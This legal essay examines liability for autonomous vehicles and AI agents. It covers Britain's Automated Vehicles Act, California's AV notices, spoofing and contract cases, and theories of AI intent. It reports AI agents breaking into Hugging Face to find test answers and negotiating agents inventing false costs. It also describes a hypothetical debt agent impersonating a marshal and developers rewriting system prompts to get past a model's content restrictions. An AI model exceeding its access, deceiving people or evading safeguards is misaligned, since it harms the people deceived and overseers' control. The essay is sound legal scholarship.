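Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Secretary of State, in practice the transport minister, to authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test", which requires it to be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the vehicle's equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Uber's test car would have failed because its design depended on Vasquez to monitor it in this way.

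The minister must judge safety with particular regard to a published statement of principles. These principles must be designed to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself, such as on motorways in good weather.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the manufacturer or a software company. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and its name appears on a public register. It is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. For journeys with no responsible person in the car, the minister can also license an operator to detect and deal with problems on the way. The operator of a driverless taxi service, for instance, might have to send help to a stranded car.

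### A traffic offence without a driver

If an authorised car runs a red light, the Act treats the car as having committed a "traffic infraction", which is anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if an individual had been in control. This is a hypothetical-person rule, like Nevada's rule on mental health care, but it also requires the minister to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind.

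Under that assumption, no one has to ask what the software intended. Running a red light counts as an infraction because it is an offence whatever the driver was thinking. Careless driving can count too, because the test is how well a person drove. Hitting someone cannot count as an intentional assault, because that offence requires proof of intent, but it could still count as bad driving.

The self-driving entity does not get a criminal conviction for the infraction. The minister can order it to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Future regulations will set the maximum penalty, which may depend on the entity's turnover. If the infraction was caused wholly by a licensed operator's breach of its duties, the minister cannot impose these orders or penalties on the self-driving entity and must pursue the operator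 instead.

### The immunity of the person in the seat

Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control while the car drives itself. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives.

A woman reading a book while her authorised car drives along a motorway commits no offence if the car changes lanes without signalling. She can still be guilty of drink-driving if she is drunk, because the Act otherwise treats her as the driver and the immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications. She also remains responsible for unpaid tolls, and for illegal parking if she chooses to leave the car.

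The car may then demand that she take over. It must give her enough time to do so and keep driving safely in the meantime. If she ignores the demand, she loses her immunity when the time runs out. But she regains it if an offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response, for instance if it carries on at full speed into a queue of traffic. If she takes over, she remains protected from the consequences of what the car did earlier, as long as she then drives as well as could be expected of a careful and competent driver.

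To rely on the immunity in court, the defendant must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. She may need the car's records to do this, and the self-driving entity may hold them. If she argues that the car failed to respond safely to her inaction, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

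None of this would have protected Vasquez. She was supposed to monitor an experimental car, so she would have counted as an ordinary driver in Britain as well.

### Misleading the regulator

The Act's main criminal penalties for companies concern what they tell the regulator about safety. A self-driving entity, a licensed operator or a company applying for either role commits an offence if it gives the minister false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its vehicles, or fails to provide required safety information. The prosecution need not prove that anyone knew the information was false, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

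Individuals can also be guilty. The minister can require a company to nominate someone, with that person's consent, to be responsible for its information. If the company commits the offence, so does the nominated person, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. A senior manager who consents to or connives in the offence is also guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

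A company might, for example, conceal that its software cannot brake hard in an emergency, as Uber's could not. If one of its authorised cars then killed a pedestrian for that reason, prosecutors would need to prove what the company had told the regulator, what it had left out, and how the omission related to the death. They would not have to show that anyone was driving or that the company meant any harm. The offence still involves human conduct, because employees write and approve safety reports.

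With these provisions, Parliament closed the gap in enforcement without making every fatal mistake by a machine a criminal offence. If a company was honest with the regulator but its car killed someone through an error nobody had foreseen, the regulator could penalise the company or withdraw the authorisation, though there might be no crime.

### A law still waiting for its first authorised car

No car can receive an authorisation until the safety principles take effect, so the immunity and the penalties for infractions are untested. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government planned to submit the principles for approval in 2027. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

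A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services opened in May 2026. The government grants the permits, but a London service also needs Transport for London's consent, as the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains. When Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles instead of using the permit scheme, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel and remain legally responsible for the journey, even while software drives. At that point no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

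### Notices of noncompliance in California

Driverless taxis were operating in California before police there had an effective way to deal with the cars' traffic violations. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. The state legislature had already passed AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026 and lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

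An officer who sees an apparent violation while a car's autonomous technology is engaged records what happened, when and where in a notice. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the next steps. The officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to someone the manufacturer sends to the scene, or send it to the company's address. The manufacturer must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

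According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV then investigates and decides how the manufacturer must correct the problem. If the manufacturer cannot correct it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. A company that fails to forward a notice on time also risks its permit. This partly answers critics who, Land Line reported, pointed out that AB 1777 itself did not specify what would follow a notice or a failure to report one.

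A ticket would do less than a notice to change how the cars drive. It penalises one driver for one violation, and a company with a large fleet might simply pay the fines. A notice can lead the DMV to examine software that many cars share, so fixing the cause of one illegal turn may prevent others across the fleet. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the rationale that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

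The notice has weaknesses too. It carries no fixed fine, so a manufacturer may pay nothing for an isolated violation. The DMV also relies on the manufacturer to pass on notices about its own cars. Britain's Act lets the regulator impose a financial penalty for an infraction without threatening the whole service.

### What a general-purpose chatbot lacks

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy can shield its user, operator and developer because it obscures the link between their choices and the harm. For ordinary traffic violations, the British and Californian schemes largely remove the need to trace that link, because the authorities know in advance which company to approach.

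In Britain this is possible because the company needs approval first. The government can refuse to authorise a car unless a suitable firm accepts responsibility for it, and can withdraw the authorisation later. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB similarly recommended that Arizona have experts review a company's plans before it could test cars on public roads. Prior approval mattered less for robo-advisers. They have to register, but the SEC does not test their software first, and it can still pursue a firm that breaches its fiduciary duty.

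In the United States, no regulator has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before its release, and an authorisation for one would be hard to write. A car's authorisation can be limited to certain roads and conditions, and the regulator can compare the car with a careful human driver. A chatbot may discuss evictions, rashes and pensions, and each subject has its own rules about who may advise and what counts as advice. Even the Investment Advisers Act may not cover a chatbot's operator, who can argue that subscribers pay for a general service and not for advice about securities.

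Sometimes a single firm is easy to identify. OpenAI, for example, both develops and operates ChatGPT, so it is as easy to identify as Waymo. But another business may build a service on OpenAI's model, or someone may download a different model and run it at home. Unless a rule assigns responsibility in advance, an enforcer then has to decide which party did what the law forbids.

Car regulators also have better access to evidence. Britain's Act lets the minister demand information, require companies to send staff for interview and, with a warrant, search their premises. Fees from authorised companies can help pay for this work. Police officers and other road users can see a car run a red light, but a chatbot's advice usually appears in a private conversation. In Pennsylvania, the investigator opened an account and questioned Emilie to find out what it would claim.

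## Can a human's intent be carried through a program?

If no firm has accepted responsibility for a chatbot in advance, a prosecutor charging someone over its output must link that output to a person who had the required state of mind. Courts have long convicted people who committed crimes through someone or something else, and in the simplest cases a program presents no more difficulty than a trained dog would. The link is harder to prove when the person chose less of what the program did.

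### Innocent agents and tools

Suppose a doctor secretly swaps a patient's medicine for poison and a nurse injects it. The nurse is an innocent agent. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code treats the doctor as if he had given the injection himself, because he caused an "innocent or irresponsible person" to act. To be guilty of murder, he must also have the state of mind that murder requires.

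Software is not a person, so it cannot be an innocent agent in the Code's sense. But a prosecutor can usually treat it as a tool, like a gun, and so does not need a rule that attributes its acts to the person who used it.

The equivalent federal provision, section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, avoids the problem because the act need not be a person's. It applies to anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he or another person did it directly. Comparing the act with a human's also helps with verbs such as "pretend", which might otherwise seem to exclude machines. Nevada's rule on mental health care makes a similar comparison, but section 2(b) applies only to people who cause the act wilfully.

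### Complicity and the missing criminal

Under the law of complicity, a person who helps or encourages someone else's offence can be convicted of that offence. The Model Penal Code requires that an accomplice have the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. A woman who lends a burglar a ladder to help him break in is guilty of the burglary if he goes through with it. Prosecutors don't have to convict the burglar, who may have fled, but they must prove that he committed the burglary.

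As Ashton pointed out, a program does not commit crimes, so a developer cannot be an accomplice to its own system. The developer can still be an accomplice to a user who commits a crime with the system. If the user is innocent, a prosecutor has to show that the developer itself committed the offence.

Sometimes a human commits the crime and a program, rather than another person, encourages it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion on the Replika app that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot's replies included "That's very wise" and "yes, you can do it". Police later caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook argues that a human who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts accept very slight encouragement. In one case the court said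 that answering "oh goody" to a murder plan would be enough. Chail was guilty as the principal, but there is no sign that anyone at Replika meant to encourage him.

### Two spoofing trials

Spoofing means placing an order on a financial market with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Large fake orders push the price up or down, and the spoofer profits from smaller, real orders. Traders lawfully cancel orders all the time, so a prosecutor's case depends almost entirely on intent.

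In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of a commodities trader whose software placed and cancelled orders in fractions of a second. Michael Coscia had hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write the software. It placed small and large orders, and cancelled the large ones after a set time, when a small order was filled, or when a large one began to fill. Park testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones.

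Coscia did not decide on each order as it was placed, but he had decided in advance when the program would cancel them. He compared his orders to lawful ones that cancel automatically under certain conditions. The court said that traders design those orders to go through if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia designed his to avoid going through. His instructions to Park were therefore good evidence of his own intent, and the program's speed and automation did not help him.

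The Justice Department had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer. He wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing and testified at Thakkar's trial in Chicago. Thakkar earned $24,000 for the work, and Sarao made more than $13 million in illegal profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. Because Sarao was guilty, there was a principal whom Thakkar could have helped. The main issue, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, was whether Thakkar knew what Sarao would use the software for.

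Thakkar said the program had lawful uses, such as placing a type of order that some exchanges did not offer. His lawyer compared him to a salesman whose phone a customer later uses in a drug deal. The judge dismissed the conspiracy charge because prosecutors had no evidence of an agreement between Thakkar and the trader who used the program. He also refused to tell jurors that they could treat wilful blindness as knowledge, and called the remaining aiding and abetting case "thin". The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal, and the government then dropped the case (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

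A hung jury sets no precedent, and a jury might have convicted Thakkar on stronger evidence. But he had built a custom tool for a single client who had confessed, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has millions of users and usually knows much less about what any of them wants.

### Quoine v. B2C2

Coscia's program did what he had planned, but a dispute in Singapore raised the question of what a person knows when his program does something he had hardly considered. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed by B2C2's owner, Mr Boonen. If the exchange had too few orders to calculate a sensible price, the software used a "deep price" of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when the usual rate was about 0.04.

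In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. Trading dried up over the next six days. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine reversed the trades the next morning, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

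Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. This defence depended on what B2C2 knew, but no human on either side knew of the trades as they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that for a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, courts should look at what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. Someone who learns of a likely mistake after writing the program, but leaves it running to exploit the mistake, therefore cannot claim not to have known.

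Critics had objected that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer only needs to have foreseen the type of mistake. It asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the deep price, and whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. He had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had never considered how customers' loans might trigger such trades. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

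Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought any human watching the trades would have seen that something had gone badly wrong, and he would have let Quoine undo them. The majority refused to treat the case as if the traders had met, since they had chosen to let their programs make the contracts.

Mance's approach may be fairer in a contract dispute, where the remedy reverses a windfall. But it would be harsh in a criminal trial, because it would treat a defendant as knowing what an imaginary observer would have noticed. The majority's approach is closer to criminal law because it depends on what a real person knew, though some contract defences can also rest on what that person ought to have known.

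### Outputs that nobody can list in advance

The trial judge in the Quoine case, quoted by Daley (2019), said the trading programs "have no mind of their own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* warns that looking to the programmer may not be appropriate when a system has learned how to make its decisions. A similar concern prompted *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, which considers programs that can give different outputs for the same input and run without human involvement.

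Determinism is not quite the right test, though, because an engineer can set up a language model to give the same answer to the same question every time and still not know what the answer will be until the model produces it. The Court of Appeal could look to Boonen's state of mind because he had chosen the price and the conditions for using it, whereas nobody at Character Technologies had similarly chosen Emilie's licence number.

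The court's focus on types of mistake is more useful for AI. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who intended one harm can be responsible for a different harm of the same kind, unless it came about too remotely or accidentally. A company that expects its doctor characters to invent licence numbers could therefore know about that type of output without predicting the exact digits.

But the type of output has to be defined narrowly. Every chatbot developer knows that its system will sometimes say false things, and if that were enough, developers would count as knowing about almost every fraud or impersonation their systems produced. A better question is whether the company knew that its system falsely claimed to hold medical licences when people asked for care.

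The court's time limit also works well for AI outputs. Operators update their systems and can keep records of conversations, so what they learn after release may matter more than what they knew on release day. However, knowledge gained after an output does not count for that output. Quoine tried to rely on an email from Boonen about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but he had sent it the morning after the trades. If he had discovered the fault earlier and left his program running to profit from it, he might have lost the case.

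### AlienChat

Chinese courts have recently convicted developers over conversations that no human at the company wrote. AlienChat was a companion app connected to an overseas language model. The trial court found that its developers had written and revised system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a user's message) to overcome the model's restrictions on sexual content. The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026).

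Police arrested the two developers in April 2024 after a user complained. Investigators sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 as obscene. All but nine of the users had at least one obscene segment. In September 2025 the court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

Both developers appealed. They said they had changed the prompts to make conversations livelier and more emotional, not pornographic, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. They had checked the backgrounds of the app's characters but not what users and the AI wrote to each other. In January 2026 the Shanghai appeal court adjourned to get expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography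 case* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the appeal court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. 刘 (2026) recounts in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that police had detained one of the men for producing obscene material, prosecutors charged him with disseminating it, and the trial court convicted him of producing it. Press reports of the final verdict did not explain why the appeal court chose both.

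"Producing" is the harder verb to apply, because users' messages prompted each obscene reply. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, addressed this point in a similar case, in which six people had altered a model so that paying users could generate sexual conversations and images. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the court saw the users' choices as confined to a framework the defendants had built. The court considered the defendants the producers of the output because they had substantial control over it and had directly caused it. All six received prison sentences, ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

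The evidence of intent was stronger in Yuyao, where the ringleader had set out to copy a foreign pornographic chatbot. AlienChat's developers denied any such purpose. Under Chinese law, they could still have acted intentionally if they knew that their conduct would cause a harmful result and allowed it to happen. An American prosecutor who had to prove purpose would need to show that the developers wanted obscene replies. If knowledge were enough, the prosecutor could rely on the prompts and on any evidence that the developers had seen how the model responded. The sample shows how common the obscene replies were, but it does not by itself show when the developers learned of them.

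### An unpaid invoice

The same AI output can follow more or less directly from what a user intended. Suppose a builder uses an AI agent to recover $4,000 from a customer, and the agent, posing as a deputy United States marshal, writes to the customer demanding payment. If the builder had written this himself, he would have committed the federal offence of impersonating an officer. Because the agent wrote it, his guilt depends on what he told the agent and what he expected it to do.

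If the builder asked the agent to pose as a marshal, he acted purposely, which also satisfies every lesser mental element. It makes no difference that the agent chose the wording or invented the marshal's name. Section 2(b) fits this case well, and Utah has a statute specifically for people who intentionally prompt generative AI to commit an offence.

Because the builder is guilty, the developer could be his accomplice, but under the Model Penal Code only if its purpose was to help him. Knowing that some users send fake official letters is not enough, and neither is recklessness or negligence. A developer that designed and sold the agent for impersonating officials would face a much greater risk of liability.

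Suppose instead that the builder told the agent to get the money by Friday, whatever it took. He had used the agent on 20 earlier customers and knew that it had posed as an official with five of them. He acted purposely only if he was hoping for another impersonation. He acted knowingly under the Code only if he was aware that another was practically certain. Ashton illustrates this standard with a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money and does not want the passengers to die, but knows that they almost certainly will.

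Five impersonations in 20 attempts fall well short of that. The Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge only for facts that already exist, not for what an agent will do next. The builder was probably reckless, because he was aware of a substantial risk and had no good reason to take it. Recklessness is unlikely to be enough for the federal offence, but it could be under a state impersonation law that follows the Code and specifies no state of mind.

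The developer cannot be an accomplice to the federal offence if the builder has not committed it. A prosecutor would then have to treat the developer as the principal offender and prove the developer's own state of mind, perhaps from test results or complaints. Ignoring a known tendency to impersonate officials could be reckless, and failing to run ordinary tests could be negligent if the lapse was gross enough.

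Intent is harder to judge when a program deals with many people. If a debt-collection company knows that its agent impersonates officials in 3 percent of cases and uses it on 1,000 debtors, it can expect about 30 impersonations. The company is practically certain that some will occur, but it does not know which debtors will be deceived. Courts do not convict engineers of murder because they knew that building a large bridge would probably cost lives. The company has a weaker excuse, since building a bridge can justify some unavoidable risk, but collecting debts does not justify impersonating officials. Even so, treating a statistical expectation as knowledge of each deception would greatly extend criminal liability, and a cautious court might find the company reckless instead.

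Finally, suppose that the builder asked only for a polite reminder and had no reason to expect anything else. He did not act purposely, knowingly or recklessly, and he was negligent only if his failure to foresee the impersonation was a gross lapse. The developer is in the same position unless it had seen such behaviour before or had carelessly failed to look for it. Negligence would not make either of them guilty of the federal offence, but it could matter for a different crime. If an agent's output led to someone's death, for example, the charge could be negligent homicide, as it originally was against Uber's test driver. If neither was negligent, they could be guilty only of a strict liability offence.

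An AI agent may also hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents offer people money for physical tasks, such as one advertised job bringing a user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. If the builder's agent, on its own initiative, hired a courier to collect the money "for the marshal", the courier would be innocent as long as he believed the story. If the builder had planned this, he would be guilty under the ordinary rule for crimes committed through an innocent agent. But if he had asked only for a reminder, nobody with a guilty mind would have used the courier. Krook therefore proposes new offences based on recklessness and strict liability.

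If the builder read the letter sent to his customer and then used the agent to pursue someone else without changing anything, he would be aware of the risk. He could no longer rely on the same excuse, and a prosecutor could argue that he was now reckless.

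## Can the system's own behaviour count as intent?

The builder asked only for a polite reminder, and no human meant to deceive his customer. But his agent produced a lie that was likely to get the invoice paid, much as a dishonest debt collector would. If a court could treat that behaviour as intent, it could find the mental element of an offence even though no human intended the deception. The parties in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the Chicago case about ChatGPT's help in reopening a settled insurance claim, disagree about whether software can have a state of mind.

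### The dispute over ChatGPT's knowledge

Nippon Life's claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and aided an abuse of the court process both depend on knowledge or intent. OpenAI's answer, which Kalish quotes from its court filings, comes down to four steps:

1. Both claims require proof of knowledge and intent.
2. ChatGPT generates text by predicting the most appropriate sequence of words from its training.
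3. A system that works in this way cannot know or intend anything.
4. ChatGPT therefore cannot have knowingly induced Graciela Dela Torre to break her settlement, and the claims fail.

Nippon Life replies with an argument about behaviour:

1. The law infers intent from what someone does.
2. AI agents persist, adapt and plan without human correction, and courts treat such behaviour in people as a sign of intent.
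3. OpenAI has itself described its agents as pursuing goals and knowing facts.
4. OpenAI is responsible for its tool, and it showed its own intent to interfere through the way it trained ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's answers could serve a goal even though, as OpenAI says, it produces them by predicting words. A chess program only calculates scores for positions, yet the easiest way to anticipate its next move is to assume that it is trying to win. OpenAI therefore also has to argue that the law recognises only conscious knowledge and intent. That is doubtful, because courts find that companies intended things even though companies have no consciousness. OpenAI can respond that courts do so by attributing a human employee's intent to the company, and that no employee took part in Dela Torre's conversations.

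OpenAI's conclusion also leaves open what the company itself knew or intended. A forged letter knows nothing, but the forger does.

Nippon Life's argument fails when it infers the company's intent from the system's behaviour. Being responsible for a tool does not mean a company intended what the tool did, and training the tool is weak evidence of intent. A company that trains a model to help with legal drafting does not thereby intend to break a settlement it has never heard of.

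OpenAI has also argued that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome. This test is too narrow for civil law, which also treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain. Ashton points out that even in criminal law, people can intend things they do not want. A patient who has a tooth pulled intends the extraction even if he dreads it.

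### The Phantom Agent

Nippon Life took its claim about behaviour from *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), which argues that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe anyone's mental state. For example, a contract can bind someone who was secretly joking if the other side reasonably took him seriously. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts infer intent.

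In the first experiment, researchers told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the job with missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, the agent rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. It changed its methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and never replaced its assigned goal with a different one, even when it gave up. In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times without templates or suggested tactics. They reached agreement every time. They also bluffed, inventing budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

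The server experiment is of little use to Nippon Life, because it shows that an agent will keep pursuing a goal someone else has set, and Dela Torre set the goal of reopening the insurance case. The negotiation experiment is more relevant to the builder's problem, because the agents deceived each other without anyone asking them to. But it is better evidence of risk than of guilt. A business that knows of such results and still lets an agent bargain unsupervised will find it hard to claim that it did not foresee a lie.

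Gervais and Nay draw much the same conclusion. They want courts to weigh five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. Only autonomy and persistence concern anything like purpose. The other three are reasons for holding a company responsible; being hard to explain, for example, does not make a system more purposeful. Gervais and Nay also oppose attributing criminal intent to AI systems, and would use the systems' conduct to hold "identifiable human principals" responsible.

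They would do this partly through agency law, which makes an employer liable for what an employee does at work. Mukherjee and Chang object that legal agency requires two persons who consent to the relationship, and software can't consent. Gervais and Nay can cite statutes that bind a business to contracts its "electronic agents" make without human review. But those statutes cover contracts, and a court would have to extend them by analogy to interference with someone else's settlement.

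In *AI agents are becoming "intentional" from a legal perspective*, Nay (2026) reports that Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 to 9.48 between March 2024 and February 2026 on an "intentionality score" created by Norm Ai, the company he runs. Nay has a commercial interest in the subject, because Norm Ai is building legal infrastructure for AI agents.

Nippon Life's other evidence is OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. It said they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and, "Knowing this", looked for a way in. This wording undermines OpenAI's argument that talk of knowledge is "fundamentally incompatible with the nature of the technology", because its own staff found such language the clearest way to explain what the models had done. OpenAI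 can fairly reply that the wording is shorthand, and that agents hacking a server reveal little about a chatbot drafting a motion.

### Defining intent without consciousness

Computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to test for it in software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it anyway would have removed the agent's reason for acting. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

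A simplified version of their definition compares two actions. Let V(a) be the score an agent expects from action a, and V(b) the score it expects from an alternative, b. Let V(b + o) be the score it would expect from b if b also brought about outcome o whenever a would. An agent that chose a over b intended to cause o if:

V(b) < V(a) and V(b + o) ≥ V(a)

In words, the agent preferred a, but would have had no reason to prefer it if b had also led to o.

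Suppose the builder's agent scores itself by the dollars it expects to collect on the $4,000 invoice. It can send a polite reminder or a letter from a fictitious marshal. It estimates that 3 in 10 such customers pay after any request, 5 in 10 pay only if they think a marshal is involved, and 2 in 10 never pay. The customer is certain to believe the letter. The reminder would therefore collect $1,200 on average (3/10 of $4,000) and the letter $3,200 (8/10), so the agent sends the letter. It also expects the letter to frighten the customer's mother, who opens his post.

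| Outcome added to the reminder | Value of the reminder with that outcome | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays whenever he would have paid after the letter | $3,200 | Yes, as its goal |
| The customer believes a marshal is involved | $3,200 | Yes, as a means |
| The mother is frightened | $1,200 | No |

The agent intended the deception, even though the builder wanted only a polite letter, and this conclusion does not depend on whether the agent was conscious. Ward and colleagues' full definition limits the test to circumstances in which the outcome makes a difference, so the agent did not intend its lie to get money from customers who would have paid anyway.

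The definition is narrower than the law on side effects such as the mother's fright, because the law can treat a practically certain side effect as caused knowingly. Ashton covers such cases with a separate definition of "oblique" intent, which includes side effects that the agent considers almost certain, either from the action itself or if the plan succeeds. In a variant of his aircraft-bombing example, the bomb will probably fail, but the bomber still obliquely intends the passengers' deaths because they are almost certain if it explodes.

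Ashton's definition of direct intent is more troublesome. The agent must have had a choice, been able to observe the result and been able to foresee causing it. It must also have aimed at the result, but it counts as having done so, even if it did not explicitly want the result, when another available action was less likely to cause it. The mother's fright would then count as directly intended, because the reminder was less likely to frighten her. So would any collision that a driverless car foresaw as possible when it set off, since it could have stayed parked. Ashton recognises this problem and remarks that a very safe car might otherwise never leave the garage.

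In the Chicago case, the result would depend on which of these definitions a court preferred. If ChatGPT's goal was to give Dela Torre the help she asked for, breaking the settlement was not its reason for helping, since refusing would have been no more attractive if the settlement were going to be broken anyway. Ward and colleagues would probably call the breach a side effect. Under Ashton's definition of oblique intent, the breach would still count as intended if ChatGPT had treated it as almost certain. There is some basis for thinking it did, because Dela Torre had allegedly uploaded a message in which her lawyer said that reopening the case was impossible.

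However, Nippon Life would need evidence of what the model predicted as well as what it wrote. The builder's agent had a known score and explicit estimates, whereas a language model's goals and predictions are much harder to identify. Ward and colleagues offer a version of their test that relies only on whether the system acts differently when circumstances change. This matches their main definition only if the agent reliably chooses the best action and changes course only to improve its score. A chatbot may change its answer merely because someone has reworded the question. OpenAI would therefore do better to argue that nobody has shown that ChatGPT anticipated a breach than that no text predictor ever could.

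### Hallevy's three models

Even if a system meets one of these definitions, someone still has to decide whom to convict. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three models:

- **Perpetration through another.** The system is like an innocent agent, and the offender is the programmer or user who employed it to commit the crime. The builder would be guilty on this basis if he had asked the agent to pose as a marshal.
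- **Natural and probable consequences.** A programmer or user who did not plan the offence is liable if they should have foreseen it as a likely result of what they did. If they were merely careless, they are guilty only of an offence for which negligence is enough. If they were using the system for one crime and it committed another, they can be guilty of the unplanned crime as well.
- **Direct liability.** The system itself is the offender, because it performed the forbidden act and had the required knowledge or intent. Hallevy argued that software can acquire knowledge by taking in and analysing information, and that it can have a purpose.

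Hallevy meant these models to work together, so convicting the system would not excuse the people behind it. His treatment of a second, unplanned crime is harsh, because someone who only failed to foresee that crime can be convicted of it even when it requires intent. The Model Penal Code rejects that result for human accomplices. His direct model is the only one in which the guilty mind comes from the system's own behaviour.

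### The case for convicting the system

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, 2019) seriously considers direct liability for "hard AI crimes", which no human intended. A conviction would publicly condemn the harm, which may matter to victims. It could also deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system if a court ordered its destruction. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own. *When Machines Break the Law* (Morales, 2025) similarly argues that exempting AI leaves "power" without "answerability".

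According to Ashton's summary, Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that software cannot deserve punishment by basing culpability on conduct that shows too little regard for legally protected interests. On this view, a system that has goals, gathers information, forms strategies and is aware of its legal duties could show the same disregard by acting against those duties. A court could infer that the system intended an outcome from actions that made the outcome more likely, and could say that the system knew a fact if it registered that fact as practically certain.

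The builder's agent might meet this standard if it had information about the law on impersonating officers and sent the letter anyway. But Abbott and Sarch did not recommend punishing AI. They thought it would require disruptive legal changes and might encourage claims that AI systems have rights, while modest extensions of criminal and civil liability for humans could achieve most of the benefits.

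If the law recognised the software as an offender, its developer could be an accomplice, an advantage that critics of convicting the system tend to overlook. The benefit would be small under the Model Penal Code, though, because a developer with the purpose that complicity requires is usually already guilty of the offence for using the system as a tool.

### No person, nothing to punish and a shield for its makers

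State laws that deny AI personhood are an obstacle to charging the system itself. According to Mukherjee and Chang, Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024. North Dakota and Tennessee exclude AI from the definition of "person", so charging a chatbot there under an offence that begins "a person who" would fail immediately.

Gervais and Nay write that several states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Even under the bans, a prosecutor could charge the company, because it is a legal person although the system is not. But courts normally find a company's intent in its employees, so if the company had no employees, the prosecutor would still lack a guilty mind.

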